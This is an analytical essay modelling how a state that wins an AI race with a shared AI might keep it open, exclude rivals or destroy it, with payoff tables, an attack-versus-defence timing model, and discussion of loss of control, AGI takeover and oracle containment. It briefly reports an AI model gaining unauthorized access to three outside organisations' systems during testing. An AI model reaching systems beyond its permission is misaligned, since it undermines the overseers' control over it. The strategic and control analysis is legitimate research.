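# Racing for decisive capability and the incentive to remove a shared AI

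## One AI, several users and a winner's choice

Several parties, usually states or companies, race for decisive capability when they expect that whoever first makes full use of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will gain an advantage the others can never undo. Most models of such races assume that each party builds its own AI. If the parties share an AI instead, the system that one of them used to win is still available to the others, and the winner has to decide what to do about it.

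Suppose two states, A and B, have access to the same very capable AI. At first both use it for ordinary research and administration, but then A turns it to strategic ends before B does. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a large lead in AI could grow from there, as the leading side interferes with its rivals' AI work and builds economic, industrial and eventually military superiority, perhaps with new kinds of weapons. If A gets that far, B can no longer compete on its own, but it can still use the AI and ask it the same questions A did. So can a third state, or a faction inside A. A can leave things as they are, lock the others out, or destroy the AI.

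A now has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals and stop them from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 and, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, defined it as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places more emphasis on the leader's ability to hold its advantage indefinitely. A is the first mover, or winner. A later actor is anyone who could use the same AI, or an equivalent, after A has won. Exclusion means cutting the others off while A keeps using the AI. Removal means destroying or permanently disabling the AI so that nobody, including A, can use it.

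Some writers doubt that any AI would give its user such an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a rival whose AI is only slightly behind, or who can steal the leader's, might well catch up. This doubt applies strongly to A and B because they use the same AI, so A's lead has to come from using it earlier or better.

### Who can switch the AI off

A's options for dealing with the AI depend on how the parties share it. In the simplest arrangement, the AI runs on an operator's machines, and the parties are customers who send it requests through an app or a programming interface. They never hold its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. The operator can cut off one customer or all of them, and it can delete the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this control as a safety advantage of closed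 models, because a developer that discovers a hazard can patch the model or stop distributing it.

A dispute in the United States in June 2026 showed that power in use. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released a model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both versions for everybody because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026),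 a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, describes the background as concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might misuse such systems. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

For a few days, then, chosen American organisations had Mythos 5 while the rest of the world did not, which comes close to exclusion. Nobody removed the model itself, so Anthropic could bring it back on 1 July. The government also had no decisive advantage to protect, so the episode is no guide to how a winner would behave. It is good evidence that the operator controls access, subject to the state whose law it obeys. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts the chance that the government could turn the models off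 again at will among the risks to the company's planned stock market listing. Customers had no part in the decision. If A is only a customer, it must persuade or force the operator to act, which is much easier when the operator is on A's territory.

A is in a weaker position if the weights have been copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to weights anyone may download. The report finds that once weights are public, no one can withdraw all the existing copies. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real barrier to casual users, but a motivated actor can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A can destroy its own copy but no others, and it cannot cut off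 B, because B's copy runs on B's machines.

This holds even if the copies aren't public. A developer might give the weights to only two allied governments, and A would still have to reach B's copy and every backup B had made. A shared service can also become a case of copied weights without the operator's knowledge if someone steals the weights. The report states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

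The parties might instead run the AI as a jointly controlled project, with one system, several owners and an agreement about its use. Who can remove the AI, or exclude the other party from it, then depends on how the system is set up. If the machines are in A's territory and A's staff run them, A can seize or destroy the system regardless of the agreement, while B can do neither without an attack. If the partners instead encrypt the only copy of the weights so that it runs only when both supply a key, either can remove the AI permanently by destroying its own key, but neither can exclude the other and keep using it alone. If each partner keeps a full copy as insurance, control is no longer joint, and the limits on copied weights apply.

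### The race as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game-theoretic model consists of the players, the options open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of options is for each player. In the table below, A and B can each race, which means putting all its effort into turning the shared AI into a decisive advantage, or hold back, which means using the AI only for ordinary purposes. The numbers are invented for illustration.

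| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A state that races alone wins and gets 8, while its rival loses and gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of 8 or 0, which averages 4, but the expense and accidents of a hurried race reduce each state's payoff by 2.

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, so game theorists call it the dominant choice, and the same is true for B. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that competition in AI has this structure for both firms and nations: if rivals show restraint, whoever accelerates gains a decisive first-mover advantage, and if rivals accelerate, whoever holds back becomes obsolete. Its example is OpenAI,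 which began as a non-profit, then became a "capped-profit" company and later a public benefit corporation to escape limits on raising money. This is decent evidence of the pressure on a firm that needs capital, but it has little bearing on the payoffs of states, and the paper calls the dominance of racing only plausible.

When both states race, neither can do better by changing only its own choice, because a state that stopped would fall from 2 to 0. A set of choices with this property is called a Nash equilibrium, and this is the only one in the table. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by racing. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each reason correctly get 2 apiece when they could each have had 6.

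Other games have more than one equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, since neither friend gains by going to the other shop alone, and the theory does not predict which shop they will choose. A race can have the same structure if it is dangerous enough that each state would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

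### The race, the win and the decision

The 8 and the 0 in the table represent outcomes after one side has won, and those outcomes depend on what the winner does with the AI. The full game has three stages. First, the parties race, each choosing how hard to push. Then one of them wins by gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, the winner decides whether to leave the AI open, exclude the others or remove it.

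Backward induction is the standard way to solve a game played in stages. The analyst starts from the last move, works out what a self-interested player would do there, and then assumes that everyone expects that move when choosing earlier. Suppose the winner gets 8 and the loser gets 0 if the winner shuts the loser out, either by excluding it from the AI or by removing the AI. If the winner leaves the AI open, the loser recovers some ground, and the winner gets 5 and the loser 4. The winner prefers 8 to 5, so it shuts the loser out. Both states expect this before the race starts, so both race to get 8 rather than 0.

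If something outside the game forced the winner to leave the AI open, racing against a restrained rival would bring 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint. Racing against a racing rival would bring 2.5 (the average of 5 and 4, minus the 2 lost in the contest), while holding back would bring the loser's 4. Holding back would then be the dominant choice, and the race would not start. With these numbers, the players race only because they expect the winner to shut the loser out.

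A promise would not change that expectation. Before the race, A may sincerely offer to keep the AI open, but B knows that after winning, A would still get more from breaking the promise (8) than from keeping it (5). This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later gain both the power and the motive to break it.

The result depends heavily on how much a winner gains by denying the AI to others. If winning with the AI left open were worth 7 instead of 5, each state would race if its rival held back and hold back if its rival raced, so a binding promise would prevent a mutual race without producing mutual restraint. If the winner lost nothing by leaving the AI open, it would have no strategic motive to shut anyone out.

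Most formal models of AI races end when one side wins, so they don't cover this question. Roussel and colleagues, who model two states choosing between a race to superintelligence and a pause, acknowledge this as a limit of their work. Their race ends when one state succeeds, and the loser's payoff is fixed in advance, so the winner can't act to change it. They note that a losing state might in reality go on to develop its own superintelligence, and that this prospect would affect both the states' choices and the probability that humans lose control of an AI. They add that their states choose only once, while real ones would move repeatedly. Even the extension they propose concerns a loser that still has to finish building a system, whereas B already has a working one. B could try to copy A's victory very soon afterwards, so A would have to decide quickly.

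Older work on oracle AI, a confined system that only answers questions, came close to addressing the winner's choice. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined such systems at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2011). A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, grants in its introduction that owners could use an oracle in selfish or destructive ways, but is mainly about the danger that an oracle poses to its keepers, chiefly through manipulation.

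One of the companion paper's arguments for oracles is that groups with opposed values would want very different things from an AI that acts on its own, but would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This makes a safe oracle easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. It also means that such an oracle would serve the next user as well as it served the first, which is awkward for a winner.

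The same paper considers destroying the AI. One of its physical safeguards is a ring of high explosives around the oracle's enclosure, which a human gatekeeper could set off. This would remove the AI completely, but the paper presents it as a defence against the AI and doesn't discuss denying the AI to other people. It also warns that an economy or a society could come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody would dare to turn it off. A winner whose industry and armed forces ran on the shared AI would be in that position, and might find removal too damaging even if it held the only copy.

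## When a lead is decisive, and when sharing the AI prevents it

A winner has to decide what to do with the shared AI only if its lead is decisive, and a decisive lead is harder to get when rivals have the same system. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sets the standard for a decisive lead at complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, that a project meets this standard when its capability is far enough ahead of everyone else's. An AI that would overwhelm rivals who have nothing comparable may therefore give no decisive lead over rivals who also have it.

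Some definitions are harder to meet because they also require the lead to last, such as the one in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a state with powerful AI could reassure others. Suppose A could defeat every rival this month, but B could use the same AI to recover within a year. A would meet Bostrom's standard but not the stricter one, at least until it restricted B's access. IAPS uses a lower standard for harm to a single rival. It would count China as near-totally disempowered if the Communist Party lost power or the country stopped being a great power. A could disempower B in this sense without dominating anyone else.

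A party with a decisive advantage may or may not use it to form a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) or even a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as dangerous arms races. But a bad singleton would be dangerous because it would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants.

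Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, which might then last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress internal challenges. He added that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies essential to its own security. For A, the shared AI would be an obvious candidate for such a technology.

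### Why a winner might hold back

Bostrom's main historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's retelling of his chapter, says the United States could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike and, if necessary, carried it out before the Soviets had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the game theorist John von Neumann advocated something like this. The United States instead proposed international control in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and let its monopoly lapse after Stalin rejected the plan.

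Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation might not fully use such an advantage. Governments usually value each further gain less than the last, so a state will not normally risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of ten times as much, even though the gamble would leave it with the same amount on average. Some decision-makers stop when they have enough, or refuse certain acts whatever the reward. Others hold back because they are unsure of the result. Revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, and a bid for world power is hard to reverse.

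The conspirators also have to fear one another. In a group of a hundred, sixty could seize power and shut out the other forty, but then thirty-five of the sixty could do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Each member therefore has some reason to uphold the rules that protect everyone. A shared AI would increase this fear, since any faction of A's government with access to the system could use it against the rest. That might lead A's leaders to hold back or to restrict access to the AI.

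The other restraint is the harm a first strike would do, which shrinks as the lead grows. A nuclear first strike in the 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people. Bostrom imagines a country that could instead safely disarm all others by pressing a button, with no deaths and hardly any damage, and he expects that it would be far more tempted to strike first. Cutting a rival off from a hosted AI is much more like pressing that button than like launching a nuclear strike, so the nuclear case may lead one to expect too much restraint from A.

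It is also doubtful that the American lead was decisive. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that the gap between the two powers was never big enough to give the United States dominance. A commenter on Grace's guide points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it. Bostrom says only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. If the doubters are right, the United States had little choice but to hold back, and its restraint is weak evidence of how a winner that could dominate would behave.

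### A race between attack and defence

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein present the Lag-Attack-Defense model, which uses a comparison of times to determine which of two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) prevails. By AGIs they mean AIs that plan strategically and seek power. Each AGI goes through a takeoff, which starts when it comes into existence and ends when it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disempowers an opponent that has no defence, and a completed defence defeats any attack.

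Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can strike once its takeoff time and its attack time have passed. The follower begins later, by an interval called the lag, and then needs its own takeoff time and defence time. The leader therefore wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time.

The model assumes that takeoff takes equally long for both, so it cancels out:

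attack time < lag time + defence time.

A head start helps the leader because it delays the follower's defence, so a ten-day attack beats a four-day defence if the follower starts more than six days late. If the head start is longer than the attack time, the leader wins however fast the defence is. The leader also wins without a head start if defence takes longer than attack.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one a bell-shaped probability distribution with a mean and a standard deviation, which measures the spread. They don't specify a unit, so the examples here use days. If the mean lag is 60 days, the mean attack time 6 days and the mean defence time 3 days, the leader's chance of winning is almost 1. If the means are instead 15, 30 and 3 days, the chance is about 0.003, because the follower typically has its defence ready on day 18, twelve days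 before the attack.

They also offer a rougher method for people unwilling to guess at whole distributions, which is to estimate how likely each of the three times is to be the longest. Someone who expects the lag to last months and the other two to last days might put 0.90 on the lag being longest and 0.02 on the defence time. The leader wins if either of these is longest, so its chance of winning is at least 0.92. In the remaining 0.08, where the attack takes longest, the result depends on the exact times.

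A leader that could win may still do better by not attacking. In a fuller version of the model, the leader compares the expected value of attacking with the value of leaving the rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 8, peace 6 and a failed attack 0. The leader should then attack only if its chance of success is above 0.75. If a failed attack were instead worth 5.9, a chance of 0.05 would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a potential attacker will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

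The model has limits as a guide to states. It is based on cybersecurity, where one successful intrusion might disable an opponent completely. Its authors think a conflict between AIs and humanity would look more like a conventional war, which the model does not naturally describe. Armies, alliances and geography are also hard to express as three lengths of time. The model leaves out bargaining and lets each side choose only once.

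### What sharing does to the lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula extends to rivals who use the same AI, a case they do not discuss. If A and B have full access to one system from the same day, the lag between them in getting the AI is zero. The top two rows of the table are the original examples. The others apply the formula to a shared AI, with a fixed lag and a standard deviation of 1 for attack and defence.

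| Situation | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that A prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AIs, long lag | 60 | 6 | 3 | almost 1 |
| Separate AIs, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | about 0.003 |
| Shared AI, defence faster | 0 | 6 | 3 | about 0.017 |
| Shared AI, attack faster | 0 | 3 | 6 | about 0.98 |
| Shared AI, B starts 3 days late | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Shared AI, B starts 6 days late | 6 | 6 | 3 | about 0.98 |
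| Shared AI, A attacks twice as fast | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

Removing the 60-day lag cuts A's chance from near certainty to about 0.017. But sharing protects the slower party only if defence takes less time than attack. If attack is faster, A would have a chance of about 0.98 against a B that was only defending, and B would have the same chance against an A that was only defending.

Wu argues that a rival needs only enough of a new technology to block domination, which usually takes less time than achieving it. Wu adds that an advantage everyone shares cannot be decisive, because everyone can use it to resist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage in cyberattacks, at least when both sides invest little. If a system has a hundred unknown flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a one in a hundred chance that the defender has fixed the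 flaw the attacker found. With enough effort the defender can find nearly all the flaws, and defence may then have the advantage.

Sharing the AI could change these odds. Two parties that ask the same system to search the same software will probably find many of the same flaws, so B has a better chance of fixing the ones A means to use. But B has to fix them on every machine it depends on, while A needs only one machine that B has missed. Neither side of this dispute offers measurements of how long a decisive attack or an adequate defence would take, so the table can show only what follows from each assumption.

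Even with a common system, B may start late, and in the table a short delay appears to undo most of the benefit of sharing. A three-day delay raises A's chance from 0.017 to one half, and a six-day delay raises it to 0.98. Discussing a version of this problem, one reader of Grace's guide asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not run it as soon as it noticed the leader doing so. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computing resources.

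Lack of skill also causes delay. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a state that steals a model catches up only if it is good enough at using and improving it. The same is true of a state that obtains the model legitimately. If A's staff have spent a year learning how to turn the AI's answers into working weapons or intrusions, B does not gain that experience just by getting access to the AI.

Computing power also matters, because a party with more chips can run more copies of the same AI or run it faster. If extra chips halved A's attack time from six days to three while B's defence still took three, A's chance would rise to one half even with no lag. In the basic model, both parties have the same attack and defence times, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a more detailed version could give each party its own.

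B must also be willing to use the AI to defend itself. A government in B's position may doubt that A would ever attack, spend weeks getting legal approval, or feel bound by an agreement to use the AI only for ordinary purposes. In the model, an attack on a rival that never mounts a defence always succeeds, so access to the AI doesn't protect B if B never uses it for defence, however good the system is.

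A could also use the shared AI to build a better one and keep that to itself, so that B would lag behind as it would have without sharing. Bostrom gives an example of how such a lead might grow. A project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its follower's AI was driving most of its own improvement. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree, because in their model the lag is six months whatever the shape of the takeoff, but they accept that the shape would matter if the odds of an attack depended on the two sides' relative capability. The gap between A and B would begin on the day A started its private project, so B would have to watch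 what A was building as well as how A used the shared AI.

Sharing an AI widely favours defence in two ways. Users of the same system may not know who is furthest ahead, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that a party unsure of its position has more reason to defend and less to attack. An attacker must also beat every rival. If A had a 0.9 chance of beating each of five other users, and the results were independent, its chance of beating all five would be about 0.59.

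### Whether any AI lead would be decisive

So far the argument has assumed that an AI could give somebody a decisive advantage if nobody else had it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out the case that once AI can automate AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and the leading superpower eventually gains the ability to neutralise any adversary quickly and with little or no loss to itself. The feedback between generations is often called an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages are arguably already visible in the role AI coding agents play in AI engineering.

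People who think a lead in AI would be decisive often compare the outcome to the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that likens a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Commenters on Grace's guide observed that the Spaniards also had help from epidemics and large numbers of local allies, which complicates the comparison. One of them replied that an AI might also win by turning existing factions against each other. That is a fair answer, but if several of the factions had access to the same AI, it would be advising more than one side.

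Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. They picture AI progress as a series of levels, where a party at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a long lead, which is hard to build. They cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Better AI would not produce such weapons quickly if robotics and manufacturing lagged behind. They also cite the argument that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it.

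The natural reply is that an intelligence explosion could open a gap of many levels in a short time. *Against racing to AGI* grants that more efficient algorithms might escape the diminishing returns, but argues that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely. A state that has lost control of its AI has no decisive advantage, so this is a good reason to doubt that the leader would end up in charge. B would still have reason to worry, though, because an uncontrolled AI could disempower B as well. The paper does not call any of its considerations conclusive.

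Small groups face a further difficulty. In a contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. A commenter objected that the team would not need most of the world's output if it could control something narrower, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. The same comparison is much less reassuring for states, because a country with a quarter of world output would have to become only three times as productive to match everyone else combined.

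Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes two claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate. The first is that an AI capable of giving a superpower a decisive advantage is possible in principle. The second is that the United States could build it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. He doubts the second claim because being much more powerful than an opponent does not guarantee control over it. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and even the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal with stone-age technology, have resisted most attempts at contact.

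These cases are good evidence that it is hard to govern people who resist, at least by morally acceptable means. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to deny a rival one particular technology. A winner that only wanted to keep B from using the AI would not have to occupy B's cities or change its values. A lead too small for world domination might still be enough for that, so the winner could face the choice about the AI with a lead well short of what Bostrom's definition requires.

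Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive lead between great powers. A Lawfare article argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. As Rendall and colleagues explain, some analysts fear that an AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. But James Fearon argues in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a nuclear-armed B has a defence in place before the contest begins, and A must find a way round it before B can adapt.

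Rendall and colleagues are wary of confident answers about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that speculating about it might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison fits a contest in which only one side has the superintelligence. If both sides share the AI, B can ask it how to hide its submarines even as A asks how to find them.

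## The winner's options: leave the AI open, exclude others or remove it

The case for destroying a shared AI after winning with it rests on four premises:

1. The AI gave A its advantage.
2. The same AI could give another party a similar advantage, or enough power to end A's.
3. A can remove the AI.
4. A needs the AI less than it fears it.

If all four are true, A is better off with no AI than with one that everybody can use. But exclusion would also keep the AI from B while letting A continue to use it. An argument for removal therefore also requires the premise that exclusion would fail or be too burdensome.

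This argument resembles the case for a pivotal act, a single action, taken with a powerful AI, that stops anyone else from deploying a dangerous one. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that the first actors to have AGI must perform such an act while they are still few. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. Yudkowsky wants to save the world from an AI that nobody controls, while A wants to protect its own position. He would also destroy everyone's means of building AI rather than one finished system. His plan needs an AI to carry it out. For the same reason, a winner using the shared AI to eliminate every equivalent would have to delete its own copy last.

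### How far the premises hold

Both A and B had the AI, so the AI alone can't explain why A won. A may have had more chips, a more skilled staff or weapons that B lacked. For example, an AI that plans nuclear strikes well is of little use to a state without warheads. If A's victory depended on an asset like that, A can guard the asset and worry less about the AI. A weaker version of the premise still holds: A could not have won without the AI, and some later actor has, or could get, whatever else is needed to win.

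Even a well-equipped rival may be unable to repeat the winning move. If A broke into B's networks through flaws that the AI found, A has presumably used the same AI to fix those flaws in its own networks. Under the stricter definitions of a decisive strategic advantage, B cannot catch up by any means, so a winner sure of having that advantage would have no rival to fear.

A will rarely be sure how long its lead will last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a dispute about economic leads. Some people expect an early advantage from AGI to erode as rivals invest, imitate and shift their resources, while others think the leader could entrench its position permanently. The more A expects its lead to erode, the more it has to fear from B's access to the AI, since B only has to break A's dominance.

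A can remove the AI only if it can reach every copy, and someone might still rebuild the AI afterwards.

A may fear not only its rivals but also losing control of the AI, which would mean that the AI acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. This makes it harder to judge whether A fears the AI more than it needs it. Excluding others does little to reduce the danger of losing control, because A keeps the AI running. Removing the AI ends that danger, at least for this system, but A gives up everything it could still have done with the AI.

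### A model of the choice

Roussel and colleagues model the race using the capability gap between two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would cause, and uncertainty about the technology. Modeling the winner's choice after the race requires some other quantities. The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
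|---|---|---|
| V | Value to A of having won | 1 |
| b | Value of A's further use of the AI | 0.3 |
| L | A's loss if a rival overtakes it | 1 |
| q | Chance that a rival overtakes A if the AI stays open | 0.5 |
| q' | The same chance under exclusion | 0.1 |
| q'' | The same chance after removal | 0.05 |
| k | Cost of excluding others | 0.05 |
| d | Cost of removing the AI | 0.02 |
| r | Chance of loss of control if A keeps the AI | 0.05 |
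| C | Cost to A of loss of control | 2 |

A's payoff from each option is the value of what it has, minus the cost of the option and the expected losses. An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

- **Open:** V + b − qL − rC = 1 + 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.70
- **Exclusion:** V + b − k − q'L − rC = 1 + 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.05
- **Removal:** V − d − q''L = 1 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.93

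With these payoffs, A does better by removing the AI than by leaving it open, as the four premises suggest, but it does best by excluding B. Removal would give A a payoff of only 0.98 even if it ensured that no one could overtake A. A therefore has a strong motive to exclude B and no motive to destroy the AI.

V appears in all three formulas, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A party that has won the world faces the same choice as one that has won a single market, unless the larger prize also means a larger loss if somebody takes it away. If L were 3.4 instead of 1, perhaps because A's leaders expected to lose their lives as well as their power, A would do equally well by excluding others or removing the AI.

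Subtracting one formula from the other gives the general condition. Removal beats exclusion when

(q' − q'')L + rC + (k − d) > b.

The left side is the total benefit to A of removing the AI instead of excluding others from it. Removal lowers the chance that a rival overtakes A, ends the risk of loss of control and spares A the extra expense of keeping others out. With the values above, these benefits total 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.18, which is less than the 0.30 that A would gain by continuing to use the AI.

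The next table changes one value at a time.

| Case | Open | Exclusion | Removal | A's best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.93 | Exclusion |
| Leaky security (q' = 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 | Removal |
| AI harder to control (r = 0.15) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.93 | Removal |
| Little further use (b = 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.93 | Removal |
| Rivals gain little from access (q = 0.1) | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.93 | Open |

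If nothing else changes, removal becomes A's best option once q' rises above 0.22, r rises above 0.11 or b falls below 0.18. Raising q' to 0.15, raising r to 0.07 or lowering b to 0.25 would each leave exclusion as the best option, but all three changes together would cut exclusion's payoff to 0.91, just below removal's.

The values may well move together in reality. A more capable AI is probably more useful to A, but it may also be harder to control and worth more effort to steal. A can't use the model to judge whether a more capable AI is a better or worse candidate for removal until someone assigns numbers to these values.

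So far A has had all three options, but if A and B share a single copy under two keys, A can't exclude B. Leaving the AI open is then worth 0.70 to A and removing it is worth 0.93, so A would remove it by destroying its key. Joint control protects B from exclusion, but with these numbers it makes removal more likely.

If B has its own copy of the AI, A can neither exclude B nor remove the AI. If A deleted only its own copy, B would still have at least a 0.5 chance of overtaking A, so A's payoff would be at most 0.48. A would do better to keep the AI and defend itself.

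### How leaky and how dangerous

In the model, q' is the chance that a rival overtakes A despite exclusion, usually by obtaining the AI and using it well. *Against racing to AGI* argues that present cybersecurity cannot prevent states from stealing AI models. B has an even chance of overtaking A when the AI is open. If it would have the same chance after stealing the AI, q' passes 0.22 when the chance of theft passes 0.44. A reader convinced by the paper might put the chance of theft above 0.44 and conclude that A should delete the AI.

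However, the paper is about companies and states that are still racing. A winner that dominates its rivals could inspect their data centres, limit their supply of chips or threaten to punish theft, none of which an AI company can do today. It could also run the AI on fewer machines with fewer staff. These measures would lower q' but raise k. Removal also has to come before a theft, because deleting the original leaves a stolen copy intact.

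Foreign rivals might steal the AI, and a faction inside A might seize it too. If the chance of losing it to foreign rivals is 0.10 and insiders add another 0.13, q' is about 0.23 and removal is slightly better. A ruler who trusts nobody might therefore destroy an AI that a secure government would keep. The government as a whole might not want this, since the ruler may lose much more in a coup than the country would.

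The risk of loss of control depends on the product of r and C, and people disagree about both. In the model, removal overtakes exclusion when that product passes 0.22. If C is 2, r has to be above 0.11, but for someone who thinks loss of control is ten times as bad as winning is good, r only has to be above 0.022. Some evidence suggests that r is above zero. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI got into the systems of three outside organisations on three separate occasions. These incidents don't give a figure for r, and the systems being tested had not given anyone a decisive advantage.

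The model uses the same r for an open AI and an exclusive one, which is a simplification. Exclusion could lower r, because fewer people could give the AI dangerous instructions or too much freedom. If it cut r to 0.03, exclusion would be worth 1.09 to A instead of 1.05. Secrecy could instead raise r, because A might push the AI harder and outside researchers could no longer examine it.

### Exclusion in 2026

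AI companies and governments already exclude others from some AI models, although none of them has a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, an early version of its strongest model, to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, after the model had identified thousands of software vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some of these organisations, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access when the US government restricted the later versions in June. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

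The company also excluded people from part of a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when users of the public Fable 5 asked about certain topics, including some in cybersecurity, a less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The company still reserves the version with fewer safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), published on 30 November, announced that verified public sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through an Amazon cloud service for US government work.

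A winner could use the same method to leave the AI open for medicine or accounting while reserving the AI's strategic abilities for itself. Suppose this filtered access involved no loss for A and left B a 0.2 chance of overtaking A. A's payoff in the model would be 1.00, higher than with removal and slightly lower than with full exclusion. If the chance were below 0.15, filtered access would give A a higher payoff than either.

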